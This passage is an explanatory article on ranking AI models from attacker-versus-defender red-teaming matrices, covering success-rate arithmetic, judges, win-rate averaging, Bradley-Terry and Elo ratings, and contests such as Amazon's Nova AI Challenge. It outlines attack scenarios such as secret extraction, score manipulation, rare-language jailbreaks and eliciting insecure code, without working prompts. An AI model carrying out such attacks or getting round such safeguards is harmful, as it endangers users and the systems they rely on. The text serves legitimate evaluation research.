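# Ranking AI models from round-robin attacker-versus-defender matchups

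## What is an attacker-versus-defender matrix, and what can be ranked from it?

Red teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it fail, such as by getting it to answer a request it should refuse or reveal a secret it should keep. The attacker can be a person or another language model. In a group of models, each can attack every other model and defend against it, as in a round-robin tournament. The results form a *cross-play matrix*, a table with one row for each attacker and one column for each defender. Each cell holds an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which that attacker caused a specified failure in that defender. Researchers use such tables to rank models as attackers, as defenders, or overall.

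### How one cell comes about

To fill a cell, researchers need an attacker, a defender, a set of goals for the attacker, a limit on how often it may try, and a judge that decides whether it succeeded. For example, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in all nine combinations. They wrote 21 scenarios. In one, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's secret, and the attacker wins if the secret appears in the output. In another, the defender assesses vendors, and the attacker controls one answer in a questionnaire and wins if a particular vendor gets a security score of at least 70.

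In each battle, the attacker writes a text, the defender responds, and a program checks the response for the failure. If the check finds none, the attacker sees the response and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Each pair of models fought five battles in each scenario, which makes 105 battles per cell. The cell records the share of battles in which the attacker succeeded in any round.

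This way of counting is common, and it makes the limit on tries part of the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic for the simplest case. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, an attacker that never improves still has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Real attackers often depart from this formula because they learn from one try to the next. On three of their scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their earlier tries and the defender's replies with attackers that could not. With both limited to 15 tries, the informed attackers won 13 of 36 battles and the others won none. Across the full matrix, success rates against Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini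 were 0%, 0% and 1% after the first round, and 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% after all fifteen.

The limit can also change which attack ranks first. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attack methods on one model, and the first led by 32 percentage points. After they changed the number and arrangement of tries, the second led by 50 points.

Each row and column is labelled with a model's name, but the results also depend on the software around the model, which builds its prompts, stores the history and reads its output. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran on a single fixed model, participants supplied only this software, and success rates still spanned 26.5 percentage points across defenders and 23.3 across attackers. A matrix meant to rank models therefore has to use the same surrounding software for all of them, as the nine-cell matrix did.

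When the defender is a separate filter in front of a model, its score can also reflect the model's own refusals. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report an example in *ACEA*, an arena for pitting attack software against defence software. A minimal defence blocked nothing in thirty rounds but earned a perfect defence rate because the model behind it refused every attack unaided.

### The judge

The judge may be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot harmful text, a language model with written instructions, or a test that runs the output and observes what happens. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the success criterion researchers care about, which the judge measures imperfectly. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on the criterion,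 the mix of goals and the conditions of the attack, including how results from several tries are combined. Comparing two rates that differ on these points is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. A cross-play matrix avoids much of this problem if every cell uses the same goals, limit and judge, although a bad judge can still make the rates inaccurate.

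Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same set of outputs from two models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. One classifier put the attack success rate at 4.4% against Llama-2 and 1.9% against Llama-3. Another reversed the order, with 3.5% and 7.7%, and only this second gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A human annotator found 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to separate the two models. The second classifier had counted 34 Llama-3 responses as successful attacks that the annotator had not, and nearly all of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Because this kind of error depends on how a defender words its refusals, it would raise that defender's whole column in a cross-play matrix and make the defender look weaker than it is.

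A judge can distort a row in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods. Translation into rarely used languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. On one of the three models they attacked, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed were merely translations of the request back into English.

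Scoring with a program that looks for an exact string or number leaves less to judgment, but someone still has to choose the rule. When Jain and colleagues rescored their 945 battles with a broader rule that counts a protected string anywhere in the output, even inside a refusal, the number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152. Opus failed slightly less often than GPT-5.4 under the original rule (25 battles against 30, a gap well within chance) but more often under the broader one (48 against 34).

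### Why it is not a chess table

In the results table of a chess tournament, the entry for A against B and the entry for B against A describe the same games. If A scored 70% of the points, B scored 30%, and half the table is redundant. The two entries in a cross-play matrix come from different contests, because the models have swapped roles. These are the results that Jain and colleagues obtained:

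| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Opus broke GPT-5.4 in 15.2% of the battles in which Opus attacked, and GPT-5.4 held out in the other 84.8%. When GPT-5.4 attacked, it broke Opus in 2.9% of battles. The two break rates don't have to add up to 100%, because they come from separate sets of battles. Two good attackers with poor defences could each break the other nine times in ten, and two good defenders might never break each other. A cross-play matrix for four models therefore contains twelve independent results, one for each combination of attacker and defender, while a chess table for four players contains six, one per pair.

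The matrix may also contain a *diagonal*, the cells in which a model attacks a copy of itself, which has no equivalent in chess. In the table above, the highest rate is on the diagonal, where Gemini attacked Gemini.

A *two-legged comparison* compares the two cells of a pair to see which model attacks the other more successfully. This makes the matrix more like chess but discards information. Some contests never record that information. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 matches in which two teams of AI agents attacked each other and defended themselves at the same time, with one result per match. Twelve were draws, and most commonly neither team captured anything. Such a draw is equally consistent with two weak attackers and two strong defenders, and only separate records of attack and defence can distinguish them.

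### Where such tables arise

The best-known setting is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-defender pairs, with some models as defenders only. In secret extraction, under the rules in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), the defender protects a random string in a model's instructions and the attacker queries the model to learn it. In the code security study *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), attackers hide a weakness in a working software patch, defenders review the patch, and running an exploit shows whether the weakness is real. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses a matrix with persuaders as rows and sceptics as columns, where each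 cell holds the average shift in the sceptic's beliefs. Hidden-role games add a third role. In the version of the party game Mafia used in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), a liar and an informed accuser compete for the vote of an undecided villager.

Many studies fill only part of such a table. In the contest behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Treating the crowd as one attacker gives a single row, which can rank the models as defenders but not as attackers. An attacker's score also depends on the defenders it faces. *RedTWIZ* (2025), which describes an entrant in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, reports that one of its attack scores fell from 28.7% to 7.8% between two tournaments, and attributes the fall partly to more resilient defenders. Its own methods had also changed, so the score alone cannot separate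 the two causes. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an audit with one observation per model, recommends comparing different attacking agents under a fixed budget to separate the agents' skill from the models' susceptibility. Testing several attackers against the same set of defenders makes that separation possible.

### Three rankings from one table

A ranking of attackers compares rows, and it matters to someone choosing a model for red teaming or worried about what a model could do if misused. A ranking of defenders compares columns, where lower numbers are better, and it matters to someone about to deploy a model. In the matrix of Jain and colleagues, Opus has the highest success rate as an attacker across all its battles, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.4. Opus also ranks first among defenders, followed by GPT-5.4 and then Gemini, although the gap between Opus and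 GPT-5.4 is too small to trust.

Ranking the models overall requires deciding how much each role counts, which cannot be read from the table. Opus leads both lists here, so any sensible weighting puts it on top. GPT-5.4 and Gemini swap places between the lists, so their overall order depends on the weighting. Even with equal weights, if the two scores are simply added, the role whose scores vary more between models will largely decide the order. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) paired eight models in both roles and found that susceptibility to persuasion varied far more between models than the ability to persuade.

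### Probability, odds and logits

Percentages are awkward for measuring skill because they have a floor and a ceiling. An attacker that succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points, however much it improves. Many ranking methods therefore work with odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a success rate of 50% means odds of 1 (one success per failure) and a rate of 88% means odds of a little over 7. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds. It has no floor or ceiling, and it is zero when success and failure are equally likely.

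| Logit | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Probability | .05 | .12 | .27 | .50 | .73 | .88 | .95 |

Each step to the right multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The step from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points and the step from 2 to 3 adds only 7, but they are the same size on the logit scale. An observed rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit, which is a practical drawback because such rates are common in small samples. Jain and colleagues ran five battles for each combination of scenario, attacker and defender, and saw no successes in most combinations.

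### An example with four models

Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, each have an attack skill and a defence skill, measured in logits:

| Model | Attack skill | Defence skill |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 0 |

The logit of each cell is the attacker's attack skill minus the defender's defence skill. When A attacks B, the logit is 2 − 1 = 1, and the success rate is .73. When D attacks C, the logit is −1 − 2 = −3, and the success rate is .05. Only the difference between the two skills affects the result, so a skill of zero does not mean an absence of skill. Models do not play against themselves, so the diagonal is empty.

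| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | .73 | .50 | .88 |
| B | .73 | – | .27 | .73 |
| C | .50 | .27 | – | .50 |
| D | .27 | .12 | .05 | – |

A and B each break the other 73% of the time, so their two cells add up to 1.46. B and C each break the other 27% of the time, so theirs add up to 0.54. A is the best attacker and C is the best defender. D is the worst attacker and ties with A as the worst defender.

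We know the true skills here only because the example is invented. In a real study, the researcher has only the second table, and each entry is an estimate from a limited number of attempts. With real models, one number per role may also fail to account for every cell.

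## What do average win rates get right, and where do they mislead?

The simplest way to rank models from a cross-play matrix is to average. An attacker's score is the mean of its row, and a defender's score is the mean of its column. For the four invented models, the averages are:

| Model | Attack skill | Average success as attacker | Defence skill | Average success conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
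| A | 2 | .70 | 0 | .50 |
| B | 1 | .58 | 1 | .37 |
| C | 0 | .42 | 2 | .27 |
| D | −1 | .15 | 0 | .70 |

The averages rank the attackers correctly and put C and B, the two best defenders, in the right places. But the averages for A and D are 20 percentage points apart, even though the two have the same defence skill.

### The case for averaging

An average win rate is easy to check by hand and easy to interpret. A's .70 is the chance that A succeeds against an opponent drawn at random from the table. Calculating it requires no assumption about how attack and defence combine, so the average correctly summarises the results even if the additive model is wrong.

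If every attacker faces every defender equally often, ranking attackers by average win rate gives the same order as fitting the additive model by maximum likelihood. This standard method picks the skills that make the observed results most probable. At the best fit, each attacker's predicted number of successes equals its actual number. Because all the attackers face the same defenders, an attacker with a higher fitted skill always has a higher total, so the two rankings match. The same argument applies to defenders.

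The Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 contest between university teams, produced tables of this kind. Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, report every cell for three tournaments. Five teams built attackers, and five built defenders from the same coding model. Each attacker had 200 conversations with each defender, with at most five prompts per conversation. It won if a scanning program found a security weakness in the defender's Python code, or if most of a panel of three human experts decided that the defender had helped with a cyberattack. These are the success rates in the third tournament, in per cent, with the teams numbered by their official rank:

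| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5 | 65.5 | 38.5 | 61.5 | 83.5 | 58.7 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 60.5 | 26.1 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 35.5 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 39.5 | 12.9 |
| Average | 14.6 | 17.1 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 50.8 | |

No team both attacked and defended, so the table has no self-matchups to leave out. Fitting the additive model to it would rank the attackers and the defenders in the same order as their average win rates.

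### The missing diagonal

The empty diagonal is why A and D look so different as defenders. B breaks each of them 73% of the time and C breaks each of them 50% of the time, so the whole gap comes from their one remaining opponent. D has to face A, the strongest attacker in the pool, which breaks it 88% of the time. A can't be matched against itself, so it faces D instead, which breaks it only 27% of the time.

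If the models also attacked copies of themselves, and the additive model held there too, A and D would both concede 60% on average. The attack averages have the same bias. C is the best defender and never attacks itself, so its attack average is .42 instead of the .35 a full row would give. A model that is strong in one role looks better than it should in the other, which can create a false correlation between the two. The bias shrinks as the pool grows. Here, the 61-point difference between D's cell against A and A's cell against D is averaged over three opponents, leaving a gap of 20 points. With 20 models, the gap would be about 3 points.

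The matrix from Jain and colleagues includes the diagonal, where each model attacks itself, so it shows how much those cells can matter in real data. With the diagonal included, attacks succeed 7.9% of the time against Opus and 9.5% against GPT-5.4, which are too close to separate. Leaving it out changes the rates to 4.8% and 11.0%, which a simple significance test would treat as different (p ≈ .02). Opus was the strongest attacker of the three, so its defense score improves most when it doesn't face itself. Including the diagonal doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because a model may be unusually good or bad at attacking a copy of itself.

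Another remedy is to compare two defenders only on the attackers that both have faced. A and D have both faced B and C, and each concedes 62% on average against them. But the set of shared attackers then changes from pair to pair, so with real data the pairwise results may not be consistent with a single ranking.

Older contests had this problem too. *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes one about models that predict from a customer's transactions whether they will default on a loan. Attackers could change up to ten transactions per customer. The organisers took the ten best participants from each side, with two entries each, scored every attack against every defence, and ranked entries by their average score. Some people had entered both sides, so the organisers removed the cells where the same person had made the attack and the defence. This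 stopped people from scoring against themselves, but it introduced the bias of a missing diagonal, because a defence never faced the strongest attack if the same person had made both.

The 2024 SaTML contest, in which teams tried to extract secrets from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, partly corrected for teams scoring zero against their own defences. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* explains that a team could enter at most one defence per model, and that its attack score was the sum of its points over all defences except its two lowest results. A team with two defences could therefore drop the zeros it scored against them, while a team with none dropped its two worst attacks. This correction works well only for a team that broke nearly every defence. The teams that broke any defences broke about 17 of the 44 on average, so they had plenty of other zeros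 to drop. Those that had entered defences still lost whatever points they could have earned against them.

### Missing and unequal cells

The missing diagonal entries, where a model would attack itself, follow a regular pattern, but other gaps can distort average win rates more. Suppose B attacks only A and C, while C attacks only A and D. B succeeds 73% of the time against A and 27% against C, and C succeeds 50% of the time against both A and D. Both average 50%, even though B is a full logit better as an attacker, because only B had to attack the best defender, C.

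Unequal numbers of attempts cause a similar problem if researchers pool all of an attacker's attempts to calculate its success rate. If B makes 100 attempts on A and 300 on C, its pooled success rate is 38.5%, and it drops below C in the ranking. Averaging the success rates of the individual cells instead gives each defender equal weight and avoids this error, but it doesn't correct for missing cells.

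In the SaTML contest, 65 teams attacked 44 defences, but they tried only 1,186 of the 2,860 possible pairings. Averaging over the pairings each team tried would favour teams that picked easy targets. The organisers instead added up points, so an untried defence counted as zero. That is reasonable for a contest in which every team has the same amount of time, but the total measures persistence as well as skill.

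The organisers also gave hard targets more weight. A team earned 1,000 points for breaking a defence in one conversation, minus 50 for each extra conversation, plus a bonus of up to 200 for being early. The organisers then multiplied the result by 0.85 for every team that had broken that defence, so a team kept 85% of its points if it was the only one to succeed and about 20% if ten teams did. A plain average gives the same credit for beating a defence that everyone beats as for beating one that nobody else can. The drawback of the adjustment is that a team's score changes with who else enters, and a few near-identical attackers could devalue everyone's successes against the defences they break.

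Crashes leave smaller gaps of the same sort. In Amazon's third tournament, 119 of Defender 3's 1,000 conversations ended in a failure, and the scoring counted these as successful attacks. Without them, the average attack success rate against Defender 3 falls from 25.0% to 14.9%, almost level with the winner's. Attacker 3 got 59 of its 72 wins over Defender 3 this way, and without such wins it would have finished behind Attacker 4. Counting crashes as losses gives teams a reason to keep their systems running, but it means that a score meant to measure security also measures reliability.

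### Floors and ceilings

The gap between two models' average win rates depends heavily on which opponents are in the pool, because percentages are compressed near 0% and 100%. A's one-logit lead over B as an attacker produces a 23-point gap in win rate against C (50% versus 27%) but only a 15-point gap against D, a weaker defender (88% versus 73%). In a complete table that fits the additive model, this compression doesn't change the order of the models.

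Real tables don't fit perfectly, so compression can also affect the order. In the Amazon table, Attacker 3 leads Attacker 4 by 7% to 3% against Defender 1, but Attacker 4 leads by 23.5% to 16% against Defender 4. Attacker 4's lead is larger in percentage points (7.5 compared with 4), while Attacker 3's is larger in odds (2.4 times Attacker 4's, compared with 1.6 times for Attacker 4's lead). Over these two cells, averaging percentages therefore ranks Attacker 4 higher, while averaging logits ranks Attacker 3 higher.

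Percentages are the right measure for estimating how many attacks will get through, because each success does the same harm wherever it occurs. Odds make more sense for estimating skill, but they are unreliable when success rates are close to zero, where Attacker 3's lead comes from 14 successes against 6. Attacker 5's average logit can't be calculated at all, because it never broke Defender 2 and a success rate of zero has no finite logit.

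### Average or worst result

A defender's average is useful to a company whose product will face many different attackers, if the table has a similar mix of attackers. A company guarding something valuable may face an opponent who tries several tools and keeps the best one, so the highest attacker win rate in the defender's column matters more to that company.

In Amazon's third tournament, ranking defenders by their worst result instead of their average changes the order considerably. Defender 2 is second on average but fourth by worst result, because Attacker 1 broke it in 65.5% of conversations. Defender 3 is third on average but first by worst result, at 38.5%.

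Worst results are less stable than averages, however. Defender 2's worst result is based on 200 conversations and has a standard error of about 3.4 points, while its average is based on 1,000 and has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Defender 3's lead over Defender 1 by worst result (38.5% against 44.5%) could easily be chance. All five worst results also came from the same attacker. If that attacker had not taken part, Defender 3's worst result would have been 36%, and Defender 3 would have ranked fourth instead of first.

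A strict worst-case rule can also leave every defence tied. At SaTML, at least one team broke each accepted defence, so all 44 would have tied if a single break counted as failure. The organisers instead ranked defences by how many teams had broken them, and gave each defending team the result of its better defence. Counting teams makes the ranking less sensitive to one exceptional attacker, but it treats a defence that a team broke in a single lucky conversation the same as one that the team could break at will.

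Counting wins over a rival can give yet another ranking. After their contest, Zaytsev and colleagues tested six defended models against seven attacks. They measured how well each model still separated customers who would default from those who would not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One model scored higher than another against five of the seven attacks, usually by a small margin. The other two attacks cut its score to about 0.54 and 0.53, while the second model stayed above 0.69 against all seven. The first model therefore had more wins but a lower mean (0.68 against 0.71) and a much lower worst score. The two damaging attacks were similar, since both used the same simple model to choose their changes, and removing either would make the means almost equal.

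### What contests add to the average

A defender that refuses everything has a perfect column. Amazon's contest therefore tested defenders on harmless requests, and expressed their usefulness as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100. The final score was

average defence rate × (usefulness / 100)⁴,

where the defence rate is the share of conversations in which the attack failed. The fourth power makes the penalty severe: a defender that loses 10% of its usefulness loses 34% of its score. In the first tournament, one defender stopped 87.1% of attacks, the second-best rate, but kept only 75% of its usefulness. It scored 27.1 and finished fourth, behind a defender that had stopped 50.3% of attacks with no loss of usefulness.

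The organisers chose this formula after trying several, and their choice decided who won the second tournament. One defender stopped 86.6% of attacks and kept 97.45% of its usefulness, which gave it a score of 78.1. Another stopped 79.2% of attacks and kept all of its usefulness, so it won with a score of 79.2. If the formula had raised usefulness to the third power instead of the fourth, the first defender would have won.

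The SaTML organisers used a pass-or-fail test instead. They checked each defence on standard question sets, set lenient thresholds, and accepted 44 of 72. With a threshold, the security score measures only security, but the method ignores any differences in usefulness between the defences that pass.

For attackers, Amazon's organisers multiplied each cell by a diversity score, which was higher when a team's successful conversations shared less wording, so teams that repeated one trick scored lower. Over three tournaments, this changed the order only once, swapping the bottom two attackers in the second tournament.

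An average can also hide *how* an attacker succeeds. Most teams found it easier to obtain insecure code than help with cyberattacks, and they increasingly concentrated on insecure code. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) suggests taking the harmonic mean of an attacker's success rates for different kinds of failure, which is low if any one of them is low. In the third tournament, the winning attacker obtained insecure code in 529 conversations and help with cyberattacks in 31. The fourth-placed attacker's counts were 61 and 85, which would put it ahead of the winner on the harmonic mean. But the experts never checked conversations in which the scanner had already found insecure code, so the winner's count of 31 is probably too low.

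Rankings also changed a lot between tournaments, especially among attackers. Sahai and colleagues attribute this to defenders training on earlier conversations, in which more successful attackers had given them more examples to learn from. Goyal and colleagues warn that if only the last tournament counts, teams have a reason to save their best attacks for it, and propose using scores from every tournament. That would make the prize fairer, but a combined score would not describe any one version of a team's system, because teams rebuilt their systems between tournaments.

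Amazon used expert judgment as well as averages to decide the 2025 final. Four attackers and four defenders played another round, then eight experts attacked the defenders by hand, reviewed a sample of the attacks, and chose the winners after seeing the scores. According to Czech Technical University's *Team AlquistCoder Advances to the Finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, the university's team had come first in the last round before the final. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* lists that team as runner-up in the final, behind PurpCorn-PLAN from the University of Illinois. Purdue's PurCL won among the attackers.

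In its rules for the 2026 contest, Amazon kept separate rankings for attackers and defenders but made usefulness part of both. Attacking teams also had to build simulated harmless users that asked the defenders' coding assistants to do ordinary tasks. The organisers of the 2025 contest had recommended a change like this because they had struggled to write new usefulness tests as fast as the attacks evolved.

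## How do Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings work when the two roles differ?

An average win rate ignores how strong the opponents were. In the four-model example, D looked like a worse defender than A only because D faced A's attacks and A did not. The best-known rating systems, Bradley-Terry and Elo, correct for this by estimating the strengths of all the models together. Both suit contests such as chess, where the two sides do the same thing and one rating per player is enough. Attacking and defending are different tasks, so anyone applying either system to a cross-play matrix must decide how many ratings to give each model.

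### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each player i a strength θ(i), measured in logits, and assumes that

logit P(i beats j) = θ(i) − θ(j).

In the Bradley-Terry model, players of equal strength each win half the time, and a player one logit stronger wins 73% of the time. Ernst Zermelo proposed the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described it in 1952.

The usual way to estimate the strengths is maximum likelihood. If i beat j w(i,j) times, the log-likelihood is the sum, over every ordered pair, of

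w(i,j) × log P(i beats j),

and the best strengths are those that make this sum as large as possible. Raising θ(i) slightly changes the sum in proportion to i's actual wins minus i's predicted wins. At the maximum that difference is zero, so each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number.

The ratings therefore depend only on the schedule and each player's total wins. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts a 1963 proof of the converse, that if total wins contain all the information about strength, the model must be Bradley-Terry. The proof takes three results that form a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and reverses all three. Nobody's total changes, so the ratings can't change either, and they can't be used to detect a cycle.

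### The Elo update

Elo ratings, which come from chess, change after every game. Player i's new rating is

old rating + K × (S − p),

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw, p is the predicted chance of winning, and K sets the size of the step. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The prediction uses the same curve as Bradley-Terry on a different scale:

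p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

One logit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Only the differences between ratings affect these probabilities, so the starting value is arbitrary. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), for example, multiplies Bradley-Terry strengths by 400/ln 10 and adds 1500.

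S − p is the gap between a game's actual and predicted result. Bradley-Terry chooses ratings that make these gaps sum to zero for every player, while Elo adjusts ratings slightly in that direction after each game. Elo ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. A is now the favourite at 54.6%, so A loses 17.5 points in the second game and finishes at 1498.5, against B's 1501.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. Bradley-Terry rates them equal in both cases.

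Giving recent games more influence suits chess players, whose form changes, but Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* that it makes little sense for AI models with fixed weights. Their paper describes Game Arena, where Google DeepMind and Kaggle rate models on ten games. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) also chose a maximum-likelihood fit for *CodeClash*, a tournament for coding agents, because ratings updated after each game depend on the order of the games and the step size. Many published "Elo ratings" of AI models are Bradley-Terry strengths on the Elo scale.

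*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared Bradley-Terry and Elo on data in which people had chosen the better of two model responses. One data set, from the website Chatbot Arena, had 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, spread very unevenly. The other had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, spread almost evenly. The paper examined trios of models in which A won most of its comparisons with B, and B won most of its comparisons with C. In the Chatbot Arena data, Bradley-Terry ranked the three in that order in 77.3% of trios, and Elo did so in 68.2%. In the smaller data set, the figures were 56.7% and 52.5%.

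Elo predicted new results better than Bradley-Terry in the Chatbot Arena data, scoring 0.90 to 0.82 on a measure of how well predicted wins matched actual wins, where 1 is perfect. Both scored 0.87 on the smaller data set. Daynauth and colleagues say Bradley-Terry scored lower because it overrates models that usually win, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fitting condition, which makes GPT-4 Turbo's predicted wins equal its actual wins in the data used for the fit. Ties may partly explain the difference in scores, because the study's Elo formula counts a tie as half a win and its Bradley-Terry formula includes only wins.

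They nevertheless advise against Elo because it is unstable. Even with 10,000 random orderings of the smaller data set, a second run of 10,000 ranked two of the models differently. When comparisons were evenly spread, Bradley-Terry gave almost the same order as plain win rates (a rank correlation of 0.98). Comparisons in a complete cross-play matrix are also evenly spread, so how many ratings each model gets matters more there than the fitting method.

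### One rating and a role constant

The simplest way to adapt Bradley-Terry to attack and defence is to add a constant μ for the advantage of attacking:

logit P(i breaks j) = μ + θ(i) − θ(j).

The constant works like the advantage of playing White in chess, and it is negative if attacks usually fail. Tournament organisers can also balance the roles by running each pairing in both orders from the same starting conditions, so that neither model has the advantage more often. Game Arena's organisers can do this for games like Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, in which the player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games.

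Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, estimated constants of this kind for negotiation. Thirteen models bargained with one another over a job offer, a licence and a contractor's price, and each played both roles against every opponent. The outcome was each side's share of the joint gain, from 0 to 1, instead of a win or loss. The researchers gave each model one skill rating, and added a constant for the roles in each scenario and another for speaking first. In the price negotiation, one role had an advantage of 0.47 logits, which would give it about 62% of the gain if the models were equally skilled and speaking order made no difference. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage overall.

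These constants reduced the mean squared error on negotiations left out of the fit from 0.0397 to 0.0332. Updating Elo after each negotiation gave an error of 0.0446, and ordinary Bradley-Terry, which used only who got the larger share, gave 0.0441. But a single skill per model still can't represent one model being a good recruiter and a poor job candidate while another is the reverse.

### Why a single rating keeps only the sum

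The two-rating model allows for that possibility by giving each model an attack skill a and a defence skill d:

logit P(i breaks j) = μ + a(i) − d(j).

This is the additive model behind the four-model example. It reduces to the single-rating model only if a(i) − d(i) is the same for every model. Using one rating per model is therefore valid only if the best attacker is also the best defender and any lead one model has over another is the same size in both roles.

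If that assumption is false, the single rating mixes the two skills. When i attacks j, the logit is μ + a(i) − d(j). When j attacks i, it is μ + a(j) − d(i). Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

[a(i) + d(i)] − [a(j) + d(j)].

In a two-legged comparison, the role constant cancels, leaving the difference between the two models' total skill (attack plus defence). No number of such comparisons can separate attack skill from defence skill. Fitting a single rating to the logits of a complete table by least squares gives each model exactly half of that total, apart from an arbitrary constant.

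| Model | Attack skill | Defence skill | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A, B and C tie because, in every pair among them, the two models break each other equally often. But A is an attack specialist and C is a defence specialist. A breaks B 73% of the time, and C breaks B only 27%. Someone choosing a model for red teaming could not see this difference from a single rating.

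Maximum likelihood gives a slightly different result because it matches total wins instead of logits. If each model plays its six matchups once, A and B each have 3.61 expected wins and C has 3.45, counting successful attacks and defences. A and B still tie, and C finishes about 15 Elo points behind. When one of these three models attacks another, the fitted ratings imply a success rate between 43% and 48%, while the true rates range from 27% to 73%.

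A single rating can still rank models overall, giving a logit of attack skill the same weight as a logit of defence skill. Researchers who want that weighting can estimate the two ratings separately and then add them, but they can't recover the separate ratings from the sum.

### What two ratings add

The two-rating model is a Bradley-Terry model in which each AI model counts as two players, an attacker and a defender, and attackers play only defenders. Education researchers use the same equation, which they call the Rasch model, to predict whether people will answer test questions correctly.

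Fitting the model removes the bias from an empty diagonal if the additive assumption holds. In the four-model example, it gives A and D the same defence skill. In the matrix from Jain and colleagues, the average rates without self-attacks put Opus about 0.9 logits ahead of GPT-5.4 as a defender. Fitting separate attack and defence ratings to the same six cells reduces that lead to about 0.17 logits, because it accounts for the strength of the attackers each model faced. Gemini, the only attacker both faced, broke each in 7 of 105 battles.

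The fit can also handle some cells with a success rate of zero. Attacker 5 in Amazon's third tournament has no average logit because its success rate against one defender was zero, but it broke the other four some of the time, which is enough for a finite attack rating.

### What the data cannot determine

Adding the same number to every attack and defence rating leaves the predictions unchanged. So does raising every attack rating and lowering μ by the same amount. Researchers therefore need a convention to fix the ratings, such as making each set average zero. With n models, that leaves n − 1 free attack ratings, n − 1 free defence ratings and μ, or 2n − 1 quantities to estimate.

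The data can show that A is two logits better than C at attack and two logits worse at defence. B's attack and defence skills are both 1 in the table, but this doesn't mean B is equally good at both, because the zero points of the two scales are arbitrary. Easier goals for the attackers would raise every success rate without making any model a better attacker relative to the others.

Another common convention is to fix one model's rating. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) sets Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1000 Elo points, so Haiku's published margin of error is zero even though its strength is not known exactly. The other models' margins describe uncertainty about the difference between their ratings and Haiku's.

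### Testing one rating against two

A likelihood-ratio test can show whether the second set of ratings is worth having. Researchers fit both models and calculate

2 × (log-likelihood with two ratings − log-likelihood with one).

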